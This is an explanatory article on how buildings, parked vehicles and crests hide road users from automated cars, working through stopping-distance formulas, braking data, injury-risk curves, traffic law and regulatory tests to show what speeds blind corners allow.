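# Blind corners and automated driving: how hidden hazards limit speed and driver takeover

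## What can an automated car not see at a blind corner?

A blind corner is a bend or junction where buildings, walls, plants or vehicles hide what is coming. Human drivers mostly deal with blind corners by slowing down. The sensors on partly or fully automated cars cannot see through a building any better than human eyes can.

Suppose an automated car is driving along a narrow street at 30 km/h. On the right, the last house stands at the edge of the roadway, and a side street five metres wide joins just beyond it. The car's main sensor, on the roof, will pass two metres from the front of the house. Round the corner, a child is standing half a metre from the side wall and one metre back from the car's street, about to run across it.

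When the sensor is ten metres short of the corner, it can see only a thin wedge of the side street. The wedge extends one metre past the line of the house front at the far kerb, and not at all at the near kerb. The child is outside it. The brickwork blocks the sensor's view of the child until the sensor is one metre short of the corner. A roof sensor usually sits a couple of metres behind the front bumper, so by then the front of the car is already in the junction.

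In this scene, the sensors are working, the light is good, and the software would recognise a child at once if one were in view. The difficulty is occlusion, which means that an object blocks the view of a sensor or driver and leaves a space unobserved. A person or vehicle that may be in that space is called a hidden road user. On most days the side street is empty, but the car has to approach at some speed before its sensors can detect whether a child is there.

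### Why a longer range does not help

Automated cars carry some combination of cameras, radar and lidar. A camera records light as a flat image. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the distance and shape of whatever reflects it. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. *YOdar* (2020), a paper on combining camera and radar data, reports that long-range radar reaches up to 200 to 250 metres. However, radar returns only scattered points, not an object's outline.

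In ordinary use all three need a line of sight, a clear straight path between the sensor and the object. Light from the child has to reach the camera lens, and a laser pulse has to travel to the child and back. Brick stops both, and it weakens the short radio waves of a car's radar so much that no useful echo comes back from behind it. Radio waves do bounce off walls, and engineers have tried to use those reflections to detect people round corners, but a standard radar treats every echo as if it had travelled in a straight line. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in a car's outward-looking sensors, includes indirect reflections because the delayed echo makes a target appear where there is none.

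A sensor's range is how far it can detect objects along an unobstructed line. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) treats range and occlusion by vehicles and buildings as two separate limits on what a car can observe. Extra range helps on a motorway, where a stopped lorry may be in plain view far ahead. On a narrow street where a wall blocks the view ten metres away, a sensor with a range of 250 metres sees no further in that direction than one with a range of 50 metres.

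A sensor at the front bumper reaches the corner about two metres before one on the roof, but it sits lower, so a parked car that a roof sensor can see over will block its view. Carmakers can fit both and gain a little from each, but the side street is still out of view for most of the approach.

### Four things that block the view

*Fixed corners* are the buildings, garden walls, embankments and hedges beside bends and junctions. Because they don't move, a detailed map can include them, and the car's software can allow for them before the car arrives. Maps are less reliable for hedges than for buildings, because hedges grow and lose their leaves.

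*Parked and queuing vehicles* are harder to plan for because no map lists them. Someone might step out of any gap in a row of parked cars, and the cars can create a hazard themselves when a door opens or a driver climbs out. At a junction, a queue in the next lane can hide other road users. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) bases one of its illustrations on a junction where an SUV had stopped in the adjacent lane and hid a car turning across the automated vehicle's path.

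*Moving vehicles* such as buses and lorries hide an area that moves with them and constantly changes shape. A cyclist on the far side of a bus can stay hidden for a long time if both travel at about the same speed, then appear suddenly when the bus pulls away. *TruckV2X* (2025), which presents a dataset for perception software on trucks and nearby vehicles, describes a car entering a junction where a truck hides much of the scene from it. By the time the car nears the exit, the truck blocks far less of a roadside sensor's view. The hidden area therefore depends on both the time and the viewpoint. An articulated truck can also block its own view, since its trailer swings across the view from the cab in a turn.

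*Crests* differ from the other three in that the road itself blocks the view. Beyond the top of a hill, the road surface drops below the line of sight, so taller objects come into view first. The roof of an oncoming lorry appears well before a small car does, and a person lying in the road appears last. Moving sideways does not help the car see more, because the crest hides the whole width of the road. The hidden object may also be stationary and directly in the car's lane, whereas at a street corner the usual danger is someone who moves into it. Many crests lie on straight roads, where traffic is fast.

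Obstructions to the car's view often occur together. A narrow old street may have houses at the junction, vans along the kerb and a delivery lorry coming the other way. A street with room for only one car also rules out one of the simpler remedies, changing lanes to see more, which Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) mention in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*.

### Empty space and unobserved space

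An automated car's sensors may detect nothing in a side street because the street is empty or because their view of it is blocked. A car that treats a hidden street as empty will drive past as if nothing could come out of it. This mistake is easy to build into software. A program that keeps only a list of detected objects cannot distinguish an empty street from a hidden one, because neither adds anything to the list.

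Wang and colleagues draw this distinction by dividing the map around the car into space occupied by known objects, such as the house, space visible to the sensors, and occluded space, which is everything else. With lidar, software first identifies objects from the reflected laser points. It then traces straight lines outwards from the sensor across the map and marks as occluded everything behind the point where a line meets an object. The software has to repeat the division whenever the car moves.

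Nyberg and colleagues apply the same idea to road users. Their program keeps one record of the road users that the sensors detect and another of the states that undetected ones could be in. When a visible cyclist passes behind a van, the program moves the cyclist to the second record and still accounts for them. Experienced human drivers do much the same without effort. *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* describes them as keeping a mental map of the spaces they cannot see and knowing that a car could come out of one.

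Assuming that someone is about to run out of every hidden space is as wrong as assuming that every hidden space is empty. Wang and colleagues point out that a car required to rule out every possible collision might be unable to move until it had complete information about the hidden area, which at many corners it can get only by moving. A working system has to assume something between these two extremes.

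Occlusion is only one of several reasons a car may fail to detect a person. In fog or heavy rain, nothing blocks the straight path to the child, but the signal weakens or scatters on the way. A different sensor can help, and *Data and Knowledge for Overtaking Scenarios in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that radar is particularly useful in fog, rain and snow. In the dark, a camera lacks light, but lidar and radar emit their own signals. Sensors can also fail, for instance when water gets into the housing, and a car may have no sensor pointing in the right direction at close range.

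In a missed detection, the sensor receives light or an echo from the child, and the software fails to recognise a person. Better software can, in principle, fix this, but it cannot detect the child behind the house from camera images that contain no trace of them.

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine a car with perfect sensors and software in the same position on the road. If that car would detect the child, the problem is weather, light, equipment or recognition; otherwise, it is occlusion. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects and tracks everything in its line of sight, which lets them study hidden road users separately from detection errors. On real streets, the two problems can overlap. When only a child's head and one arm show past the edge of a van, the car's response depends on both the geometry and how well the software recognizes a partly visible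 person.

### Who has to allow for the hidden road user

An automated car may have a human driver who is also watching the corner, or it may not. The usual scale for describing this difference comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. The scale runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a human could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most here. A level applies to a feature rather than the whole car, so one vehicle may offer Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and Level 2 in town.

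Every feature at these three levels has an operational design domain, the roads, speeds and conditions in which its maker designed it to work. This domain can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises throughout. In the narrow street, the driver must notice the side street, anticipate the child and brake. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the international forum for vehicle rules, likewise states that these systems support but never replace the driver, who remains responsible. It requires them to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes are on the road, and to warn and finally stop the car if the driver does not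 respond. It also acknowledges that such checks cannot directly detect a wandering mind, so a driver who is looking straight ahead but thinking about something else may pass every check and still not anticipate the child.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. That person must still resume driving when the system gives a takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". A typical reason would be that lane markings have become unreadable for a long stretch. SAE International distinguishes watching from being receptive with the example of a ringing telephone, which people notice without having monitored it. The person in a Level 3 car has to be receptive in this sense but need not have been looking at the corner.

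A takeover request therefore suits problems that the system can foresee. If the system sends one when the child appears, the driver has to look up, work out what is happening and brake within the last few metres. To be safe in the narrow street, a Level 3 system would have to request a takeover well before the corner or handle the corner without help. Regulators have so far found it simpler to keep early systems away from such places. UNECE's rules for automated lane keeping, its first for a system that does the driving itself, allowed use only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated, and at first only up to 60 km/h. Those conditions exclude ordinary street corners, but the systems still have to deal with crests, bends and stopped vehicles.

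A Level 4 system needs no human driver within its operational design domain. When it meets something it cannot handle, it has to reach a safe state by itself, for example by stopping at the roadside. Driverless taxis work at this level on city streets, so they encounter blind corners. Some operators have remote staff who can advise a car that is stuck, but SAE International's definition of remote assistance excludes driving in real time, so the car has to brake for a hidden child without their help.

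UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global regulations for driverless cars in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. That standard is hard to apply at a blind corner without first deciding what a competent human would do there and at what speed they would drive.

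The level of automation determines who is responsible for the child behind the house, but it does not make the child easier to detect. Only three responses are possible at any level.

- The car can slow down until it is able to stop within the space its sensors have observed. How slow is that, what may the car assume about people it has not detected, and how much delay will passengers and other traffic put up with?
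- A human can stay ready to act. Can someone who has not been steering, and perhaps not looking, take over in the time that a blind corner leaves?
- The car can learn sooner what is round the corner, from reflected signals that its own sensors pick up or from a radio message sent by another vehicle or by equipment in the street. Is that information reliable enough for the car to drive faster because of it, and what should the car do when no message comes?

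## How fast can a car go if it must stop for what it cannot see?

The most cautious rule for a blind corner is that a car should always be able to stop before the first point where a hidden road user could cross its path. Human drivers already have a version of this rule. German law requires them to be able to stop within the distance they can see, and the UK Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)* gives the same advice for fog. For an automated car, engineers have to express the rule numerically.

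### From distance to speed

Stopping distance has two parts. During the response time *t* the car keeps its speed *v*, so it covers *vt*. Then it brakes. If it loses speed evenly at a rate *a*, it needs *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its starting speed on the way, so it covers *v*²/2*a*. The car can stop within a distance *s* if

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* < *s*

Solving this for the speed gives

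*v* < √(*t*²*a*² + 2*as*) − *ta*

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, use this formula with a response time of 1 second and braking of 6.5 m/s², which slows the car by about 23 km/h each second. If the possible collision point is 10 metres ahead, *ta* is 6.5, the square root is 13.1, and the car must stay below 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h. At that speed, it would travel 6.6 metres before the brakes acted and another 3.4 metres while braking.

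The table gives the highest speed, in km/h, for other distances and conditions.

| Response time and braking | 5 m | 10 m | 20 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s, 6.5 m/s² | 14 | 24 | 39 | 71 |
| 0.5 s, 6.5 m/s² | 20 | 31 | 48 | 81 |
| 1 s, 13 m/s² (beyond ordinary tyres) | 15 | 28 | 48 | 91 |
| 1 s, 4 m/s² (packed snow, winter tyres) | 13 | 21 | 33 | 59 |
| 1 s, 2 m/s² (ice, winter tyres) | 10 | 17 | 26 | 44 |
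| 1 s, 1 m/s² (ice, poor tyres) | 8 | 13 | 19 | 33 |

At 5 metres, halving the response time raises the limit by 6 km/h, while doubling the braking raises it by less than 2 km/h. The two changes raise it by about the same amount at 20 metres, and beyond that better braking raises it more. Response time matters more at short distances because the car does not slow down until the brakes act. With a response time of 1 second, even a car that could stop instantly once it braked would have to stay below 18 km/h, because at any higher speed it would travel the 5 metres before braking.

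Distances this short are normal among parked cars. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulated a pedestrian walking out from between two parked cars. A car whose program ignored the hidden space first detected the pedestrian from 5 metres away, compared with 6.5 metres for a car whose program allowed for it. With the values above, a car could stop within those distances from 14 and 17 km/h respectively.

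Graubohm and colleagues use a response time of 1 second, although they note that software may need 0.4 seconds or less to classify and track a new road user. The response time must also cover the delay until the brakes act. The longer figure also allows for the car's lag in slowing down, since its actual speed often exceeds a limit that is falling quickly. Safely halving the response time would help more at a blind corner than fitting better brakes.

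### Wet and icy roads

The braking rate depends mostly on the tyres and the road surface. *Test av åretruntdäck* (Hjort, Bruzelius and colleagues, 2023), a Swedish study of all-season tyres, measured it on a single Volvo XC60 with 21 different sets of tyres. The car braked at 7.7 to 10.7 m/s² on dry asphalt and 6.9 to 10.1 m/s² on wet asphalt, so even the worst wet result was better than 6.5 m/s². The real margin is smaller, though, because the measurements cover only the part of each stop in which the anti-lock system was fully active and leave out the moment when the brakes build up force.

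The Highway Code says that stopping distances at least double in the wet, but no tyre in the Swedish test lost more than about 11% of its dry-road braking. The test used new tyres in warm weather on a track without deep puddles, whereas a rule for all drivers also has to cover worn tyres and standing water. An automated car that relied on the Swedish figures would need data on the condition of its tyres.

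Snow and ice greatly reduce braking. With a good winter tyre, the Volvo decelerated at 3.7 to 4.2 m/s² on packed snow and 2.0 to 2.2 m/s² on ice. The two summer tyres achieved only about a half to two-thirds of the winter tyre's deceleration on ice. With the worse of them, the braking distance on ice was roughly nine times as long as on dry asphalt, close to the tenfold increase that the Highway Code warns of.

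Heavy vehicles need even more distance to stop. In tests on snow at a Finnish airfield by the tyre maker Nokian Heavy Tyres, a passenger car stopped from about 80 km/h in 110 metres and a 40-tonne lorry with a semi-trailer in 203 metres (Siltanen, 2026, *Improving Winter Braking Safety for Heavy Vehicles*). Their average braking was about 2.2 and 1.2 m/s² respectively. At those rates, with 50 metres of clear road ahead and a response time of 1 second, the car could travel at up to 46 km/h and the lorry at up to 35 km/h and still stop within that distance.

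Ice lowers the limit least, in km/h, where the view is shortest. At 5 metres it lowers the limit from 14 to 10 km/h, because the car covers most of the distance before it starts to brake. At 50 metres it lowers the limit by 27 km/h. Road designers, who work with long sight lines, assume much gentler braking than 6.5 m/s². The Texas transport department (TxDOT) uses 3.4 m/s² in *Sight Distance*, which at 20 metres would cut the limit from 39 to 31 km/h.

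### What comes into view at a corner

The formula needs a value for *s*, and at a street corner that value depends on where the hidden road user is and when the sensor first detects them. Return to the narrow street, where the car's roof sensor passes 2 metres from the front of the house. A straight line from the sensor past the corner of the house marks the edge of the view. If the sensor is *d* metres short of the corner, then along a path 2 metres beyond the side wall it can see

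2 × 2 / *d* metres

into the side street. The first 2 is the sensor's distance from the line of the house front and the second is the distance of the path from the side wall. From 10 metres away the sensor sees 0.4 metres up that path, and from 2 metres away it sees 2 metres. The view opens very slowly and then all at once.

Now a cyclist rides out of the side street along that path at 5 m/s (18 km/h) while the car approaches at 30 km/h. The car is 2 metres wide, so its near side passes 1 metre from the house, and its front bumper is 2 metres ahead of the sensor. The dangerous case is a cyclist who reaches the point where the paths cross at the same moment as the bumper. A cyclist who arrives earlier comes into view earlier, and one who arrives later rides into the car's side.

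When the sensor is 10 metres short of the corner, this cyclist is 5 metres back from the line of the house front, and the sensor can see only 0.4 metres past that line. At 5 metres, the cyclist is 2 metres back and the sensor can see 0.8 metres. The front wheel comes into view when the bumper is about 3.5 metres from the cyclist's path, 0.43 seconds before the collision. With a response time of 1 second, the car hits the cyclist at 30 km/h, before it has begun to brake.

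The car would have to approach at about 3 km/h, slower than walking pace, to stop for this cyclist. With a response time of half a second, it could approach at nearly 9 km/h. Both figures assume that the cyclist neither brakes nor swerves and that the software reacts as soon as any part of a wheel is visible.

Moving the sensor forward also helps, but how much depends on which side it is on. A sensor on the front corner nearest the house passes only 1 metre from the wall, and at 30 km/h it detects the cyclist at 3.7 metres, hardly better than the roof sensor. A sensor on the opposite front corner, 3 metres from the wall, detects the cyclist at 5 metres, 0.6 seconds before the collision. That is still too late at 30 km/h, but the highest speed from which the car could stop in time rises from 3 to more than 9 km/h.

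The car can also keep further from the wall. If it moves 1 metre out, the roof sensor detects the cyclist 5.2 metres away instead of 3.5. With more lateral clearance, the sideways gap between the car's path and the object blocking the view, the sensor can see further round the corner and the hidden road user has further to go before reaching the car's path.

### Bends, crests and oncoming cars

At a bend or crest, the hazard may already be in the car's own lane, in which case *s* is the length of road in view. On a one-lane street that curves round a house, a sensor that follows a circle of 30 metres' radius and passes 2 metres from the wall can see about 22 metres of road. At that distance, the car can travel at up to 42 km/h and still stop for a stationary obstacle, such as a parked delivery van.

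If a second car comes the other way, both have to stop within the same 22 metres. If each can use only half of that, 11 metres, the limit falls to 26 km/h. German law requires drivers to be able to stop within half the distance they can see on roads so narrow that oncoming traffic could be in danger. The rule protects a car only if the oncoming driver follows it too. A driver approaching at 40 km/h, with the same brakes and response time, would need nearly 21 of the 22 metres, leaving the automated car almost no room to stop.

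Suppose a road curves over a hilltop with a radius of 400 metres, the sensor is 1.8 metres above the road, and an object beyond the crest is half a metre high. The sensor first detects the object when the straight line from the sensor to the top of the object just touches the road. That point is about 38 metres from the sensor and 20 metres from the object, so the object is 58 metres away when detected. The car can stop within that distance from 78 km/h on a dry road, but from only 48 km/h on ice.

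Nyberg and colleagues simulated this kind of hazard with a car whose sensor range shrinks steadily as it nears the crest. They ran the simulation once with an empty road beyond the crest and once with a stationary vehicle there. The car has to travel at the same speed in both runs until it can see over the crest.

### Passing parked vehicles

Graubohm and colleagues worked out the case of parked vehicles in the most detail. In their model, a person may be standing out of view just beyond the front of a parked vehicle, about to cross. The car has to be able to stop for that person if they could get in front of it in time. If *D* is the shortest distance from the hidden person to the car's path, *u* is the person's speed and *s* is the distance from the front of the car to the collision point, the hidden space matters as long as

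*D* / *u* ≤ *s* / *v*

The left side is the time the person needs to reach the car's path, and the right side is the time the car needs to reach the collision point. If the car gets there first, the person can only walk into its side. Graubohm and colleagues don't limit the car's speed to prevent that kind of collision, since a pedestrian can also walk into the side of a stationary car.

A person 1 metre from the car's path, walking briskly at 1.6 m/s, needs about 0.6 seconds to reach it. At 30 km/h the car covers 5.2 metres in that time, so for the last 5.2 metres the person can no longer get in front of it. A slower car takes longer to cover the same stretch, so the hidden space matters for longer. Slowing down a little may therefore not help a pedestrian whom a faster car would already have passed, but it gives the driver or the program more time to react to everyone else.

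The same condition shows how much lateral clearance a car needs if it is not to slow down at all. If the sensor cannot see past the parked vehicle until the person steps out, the clearance has to be at least

*u* × (*t* + *v*/2*a*)

If the car responds in 1 second and brakes at 6.5 m/s², the clearance needed for the brisk walker is 2.6 metres at 30 km/h and 3.3 metres at 50 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run at about 10 km/h. For a child running at that speed, the clearance needed at 30 km/h grows to about 4.6 metres, which few streets with parked cars have to spare.

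When the clearance is under 1.6 metres, the walker reaches the car's path before the brakes can act. No speed then passes the test until the sensor starts to see round the front of the parked vehicle. On a straight street, Graubohm and colleagues describe that gradual opening of the view with

*D* = *c* + (*c* + *y*) × *w* / (*s* − *x*)

where *c* is the lateral clearance, *w* is the width of a human body, and *x* and *y* give the sensor's position forwards and sideways from the car's front corner on the parked side. The second term is the extra distance that a person has to stand back to stay completely out of view. For a body half a metre wide, a clearance of 1 metre and a sensor on the far front corner of a car 2 metres wide, *D* is 1.15 metres when the car is 10 metres away and 2.5 metres when it is 1 metre away. The hidden person has to stand further and further back, until they can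 no longer reach the car's path first and the limit lifts.

How much the car must slow down depends heavily on where its sensors are. The simulated test vehicle had sensors on all four corners, each with a 270-degree field of view. Graubohm and colleagues say that with sensors only on the roof or behind the windscreen, the car would have had to slow down even more when passing close to large vehicles.

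The first simulation placed a single large recreational vehicle beside a road with a 50 km/h limit. Oncoming traffic left the car a clearance of 1 metre. The simulation used a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a response time of 1 second and braking of 6.5 m/s². The car had to begin slowing about 20 metres before it drew level with the back of the parked vehicle, and for a short distance its maximum safe speed was below 1 m/s.

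In the second, harder simulation, three recreational vehicles stood along a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, and oncoming traffic forced the 2.1-metre-wide car to pass them with only 0.325 metres of clearance. Graubohm and colleagues compared three versions of the car. One did not account for hidden people, one used the moderate assumptions above, and one used extreme assumptions: a very slow response, black ice and pedestrians who run as fast as sprinters.

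| | No allowance for hidden people | Moderate assumptions | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed limit | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed past the parked vehicles | 30 km/h | 10 km/h | 2 km/h |
| Average speed over the whole stretch | 30 km/h | 17 km/h | 7 km/h |
| Travel time | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

The times and speeds imply a stretch of about 140 metres. Under moderate assumptions, the car lost just over 12 seconds on it and slowed to less than walking pace at each of the three vehicles. Under extreme assumptions, its lowest speed limit was about 6 millimetres a second, effectively a stop. Graubohm and colleagues call the braking extremely uncomfortable for passengers.

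The simulation covers a single, deliberately hard case. Recreational vehicles are tall enough to block a roof sensor, and the car passes them with only 0.325 metres of clearance. Along a row of ordinary cars with low bonnets, a roof sensor could often rule out a hidden pedestrian well before the car arrived. The result is therefore a poor guide to the average delay on a normal street. Estimating that would require knowing how often cars pass tall vehicles this closely.

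Even the cautious car does not avoid every collision. Graubohm and colleagues note that adults can run at more than 10 m/s, that children on bicycles or roller skates may be faster still, and that braking deceleration in winter can fall below 1 m/s². Someone could also jump out of one of the parked vehicles, a case their model leaves out. Under the moderate assumptions, the car must slow almost to a standstill to protect a brisk walker on a decent road surface. Whether it should allow for more or less than that depends on which assumptions are reasonable, and Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide this alone.

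### If the car cannot stop in time

So far the test has been whether the car stops before the collision point. It treats a touch at 3 km/h and a crash at 50 km/h as the same failure, although the first might leave a bruise and the second could kill. A second measure is the speed at which the car would strike the person. If the brakes have acted before the car arrives, that speed is

√(*v*² − 2*a*(*s* − *vt*))

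If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, again with a response time of 1 second and braking of 6.5 m/s², a car travelling just under 24 km/h stops in time. At 26 km/h it hits the pedestrian at 14 km/h, and at 30 km/h it hits them at 25 km/h. At 36 km/h or more it hits them at full speed, because it covers the 10 metres before the brakes act. Close to the stopping limit, a few km/h of extra approach speed therefore raises the impact speed by much more.

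*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) estimates the risk of injury to pedestrians at those impact speeds. Monfort and Mueller, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup struck a pedestrian. Investigators had estimated each impact speed from the scene, from crash reconstruction or from the vehicle's data recorder. Because severe crashes are more likely to end up in crash databases, Monfort and Mueller weighted the cases to match the national pattern of injuries.

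They found a 10% risk of serious or fatal injury at 24 km/h, a common benchmark for a "safe" impact speed, and a 50% risk at 49 km/h. The risk of death alone was 10% at about 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. In the example above, their formula gives a serious injury risk of about 11% for the car that was doing 30 km/h and had time to brake, and about 33% for a car that was doing 40 km/h and did not.

The risk of serious injury also depends on the vehicle's shape. As impact speed increased from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk rose from 9% to 52% for a car of median height and from 11% to 91% for a pickup of median height, whose bonnet edge was 33 centimetres higher. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) reports that cutting the impact speed from 30 to 25 mph (48 to 40 km/h) lowers the risk from 50% to 32%.

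These curves fit the child behind the house poorly. Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16 because a child's height changes where the vehicle strikes the body. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues included children in a study of German crashes with 2,524 frontal strikes by passenger vehicles. They found that children were at higher risk of injury than young adults, and the oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury. Using the IIHS curve to set a car's speed near a school could therefore underestimate the danger.

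For cyclists, *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) gives an injury-risk curve, also based on German crash data. The probability of a severe or fatal injury was above 20% at an impact speed of 20 km/h and almost 80% at 60 km/h. The study uses only two injury categories, "slight" and "severe or fatal", so its percentages are not directly comparable with the American ones.

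Graubohm and colleagues report that the EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles already includes a requirement based on impact speed. A car must slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction. They consider this physically impossible in some situations, and the formula supports this. A car doing 30 km/h with a response time of 1 second needs about 13 metres to slow to 10 km/h. If the pedestrian appears closer than that, the car can meet the requirement only if it approached more slowly.

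Cars could go faster if engineers accepted an impact at 24 km/h as the worst outcome instead of requiring a full stop. The speed limit would rise from 39 to 44 km/h with 20 metres to the collision point, and from 24 to 30 km/h with 10 metres. With 5 metres it would rise from 14 to 24 km/h, because a car that cannot brake in time must already be travelling no faster than the accepted impact speed. The gain is largest at the closest corners, where the stopping rule slows traffic most. However, an adult who stepped out at the worst moment would have a one-in-ten chance of serious injury, and the total harm would depend on how often people do so.

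## What may the car assume about people it cannot see?

Every safe speed worked out so far depends on guesses about whether a hidden person is there, how close to the road they stand and how fast they will move. A human driver makes these guesses without thinking and has to defend them only after a crash. The developer of an automated car makes them in advance for a whole fleet, as Graubohm and colleagues point out, and has to write them down as numbers. Traffic law gives developers some guidance but leaves the hardest cases open.

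### The duty to stop within the visible distance

Rule 126 of Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop "well within the distance" they can see to be clear. Section 3 of the German road code makes this a legal duty, and on narrow roads it requires drivers to be able to stop within half the distance they can see.

American courts developed the same rule from accident cases, and by the late 1920s lawyers were calling it the "assured clear distance ahead". Some states, including Ohio, Michigan and Pennsylvania, have put it in their statutes. A driver who breaks it there commits an offence and, after a crash, has to rebut a presumption of negligence. Courts have disagreed mostly about exceptions for sudden emergencies.

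The rule is easy to apply at a crest or a bend, because the clear distance ends where the road goes out of view. It is ambiguous beside a row of parked vans, where the driver may see a hundred metres of empty lane but a child could enter it three metres ahead. If only the lane counts, the rule sets no limit below the posted one. If the gaps between vans also count, the clear distance ends at the next gap.

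Some American courts have taken the stricter view that the clear distance can end wherever a driver should reasonably expect something to appear, so it is shorter on roads with many side entrances. BGN, a German workplace accident insurer, warns in an advice sheet on braking that 50 km/h can be too fast in a street with parked cars because people may run out between them. Neither the courts nor BGN give a speed that would be slow enough.

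### Trusting other people to obey the rules

Drivers can pass such gaps at normal speed because the principle of trust allows them to assume that other people will follow traffic rules unless something suggests otherwise. A driver does not have to expect every adult on the pavement to run into the road. American drivers on a through road may likewise assume that traffic from side roads will give way, unless they can tell that it is unable to. Trust does not excuse a driver who could have avoided a crash. The Highway Code rules do not give anyone the right of way in any circumstance, and drivers should give way whenever that helps to avoid an incident.

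Graubohm and colleagues write that in Germany the principle covers only adults who show no clear sign of impaired judgement. Section 3 of the road code requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people who need help by slowing down and being ready to brake. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1969) held that a driver who notices children at the roadside must slow down enough to prevent an accident if they try to cross.

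These duties are hard to apply to a child the driver cannot see. The Austrian ruling concerns children the driver has noticed. A cautious reader of the German code might conclude that drivers may never assume that a gap between parked cars is empty, since it can hide a child more easily than an adult. But the code also forbids driving slowly enough to hold up traffic without good reason. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent drivers do not usually slow to a crawl in case a child is hidden. They drive as if the gap were empty, and it nearly always is.

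### Mobileye's test of blame

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology, tried to turn such duties into formulas. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) framework defines when an automated car is to blame for a collision. Under RSS, a car that hits a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstruction is not to blame if it meets two conditions:

- It stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian first becomes visible to it.
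- Between that moment and the collision, its average speed is lower than the pedestrian's.

The speed condition can be very strict. A brisk walker (1.6 m/s, or 5.8 km/h) who steps out 1 metre from the car's path reaches that path before a car with a 1-second response time begins to brake. The car is free of blame only if it was already travelling at less than 5.8 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that RSS may require speeds below 10 km/h near hidden spaces even when nobody appears.

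They find this hard to reconcile with Mobileye's other statements. Mobileye also considered a car that allows for the fastest possible human runner. It would have to drive at less than 1 m/s even when passing parked cars at a distance of 5 metres, because a sprinter at 10 m/s covers that distance in half a second. Mobileye rejected this worst-case assumption because the resulting driving would be "too defensive" and unlike normal human driving, but its own conditions still require a car to drive very slowly past a gap that might hide an ordinary walker.

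The speed condition also becomes looser as the pedestrian moves faster. If a sprinter runs out at 10 m/s, the car may average up to 36 km/h and still be free of blame, although a sprinter is harder to avoid than a walker. This makes some sense as a rule about fault, since people who run into the road without looking bear much of the responsibility, but it is a poor guide to the danger. Graubohm and colleagues object that RSS is mainly designed to rule out responsibility and does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They add that Mobileye has not disclosed the assumptions behind its two conditions or its estimate of that risk.

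### Putting the assumptions in writing

IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, addresses undisclosed assumptions by listing what a safety model must make assumptions about in a set of common traffic situations, such as how fast other road users might be moving and how hard they might accelerate or brake. Developers must choose values that cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour. The standard does not set the values, so two companies could both follow it and approach the same corner at different speeds.

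For a parked van, the list of assumptions is short. It includes the values in the stopping formula, the speed and size of the hidden person and, according to Graubohm and colleagues, how well the sensors can recognise that a space is hidden. If a developer publishes these values, anyone can calculate the resulting speed and dispute it. They cannot do so if the company says only that its car "slows for hidden hazards".

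### The child in the Euro NCAP test

Official tests also contain assumptions about hidden pedestrians. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, includes a test in which a child-sized dummy moves out at 5 km/h from behind a large parked vehicle. In the 2021 version, the car passes the parked vehicle with 1 metre of clearance, and testers time the dummy so that, without braking, the car would hit it with the middle of its front. The score depends on whether the car's automatic emergency brakes prevent a collision at various speeds. IIHS, the American insurers' institute, runs a very similar test.

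For a car 2 metres wide, the dummy has to cover 2 metres from the side of the parked vehicle to the middle of the car, which takes 1.4 seconds. At 30 km/h, the car is 12 metres away when the dummy appears. With braking of 6.5 m/s² and a response time of half a second, it stops after 9.5 metres and passes the test. If the dummy moved at the 10 km/h of a running child, it would appear when the car was only 6 metres away, and the car would hit it at 24 km/h.

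The test measures how quickly a car reacts when it arrives at a set speed. An automated car might slow down before it reached the parked vehicle, as it should, and the dummy would then cross well ahead of it. The international association of car manufacturers pointed out this problem in 2019. To adapt the test for automated cars, testers would have to match the dummy's movement to each car's actual speed and also score how the car approaches.

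### The European Union's 20 km/h requirement

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires them to anticipate danger from road users who are out of view, but it does not specify by how much they should slow down. The numbers come in an annex on traffic scenarios:

- At speeds of up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who crosses at up to 15 km/h.
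- If the pedestrian or cyclist was hidden, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

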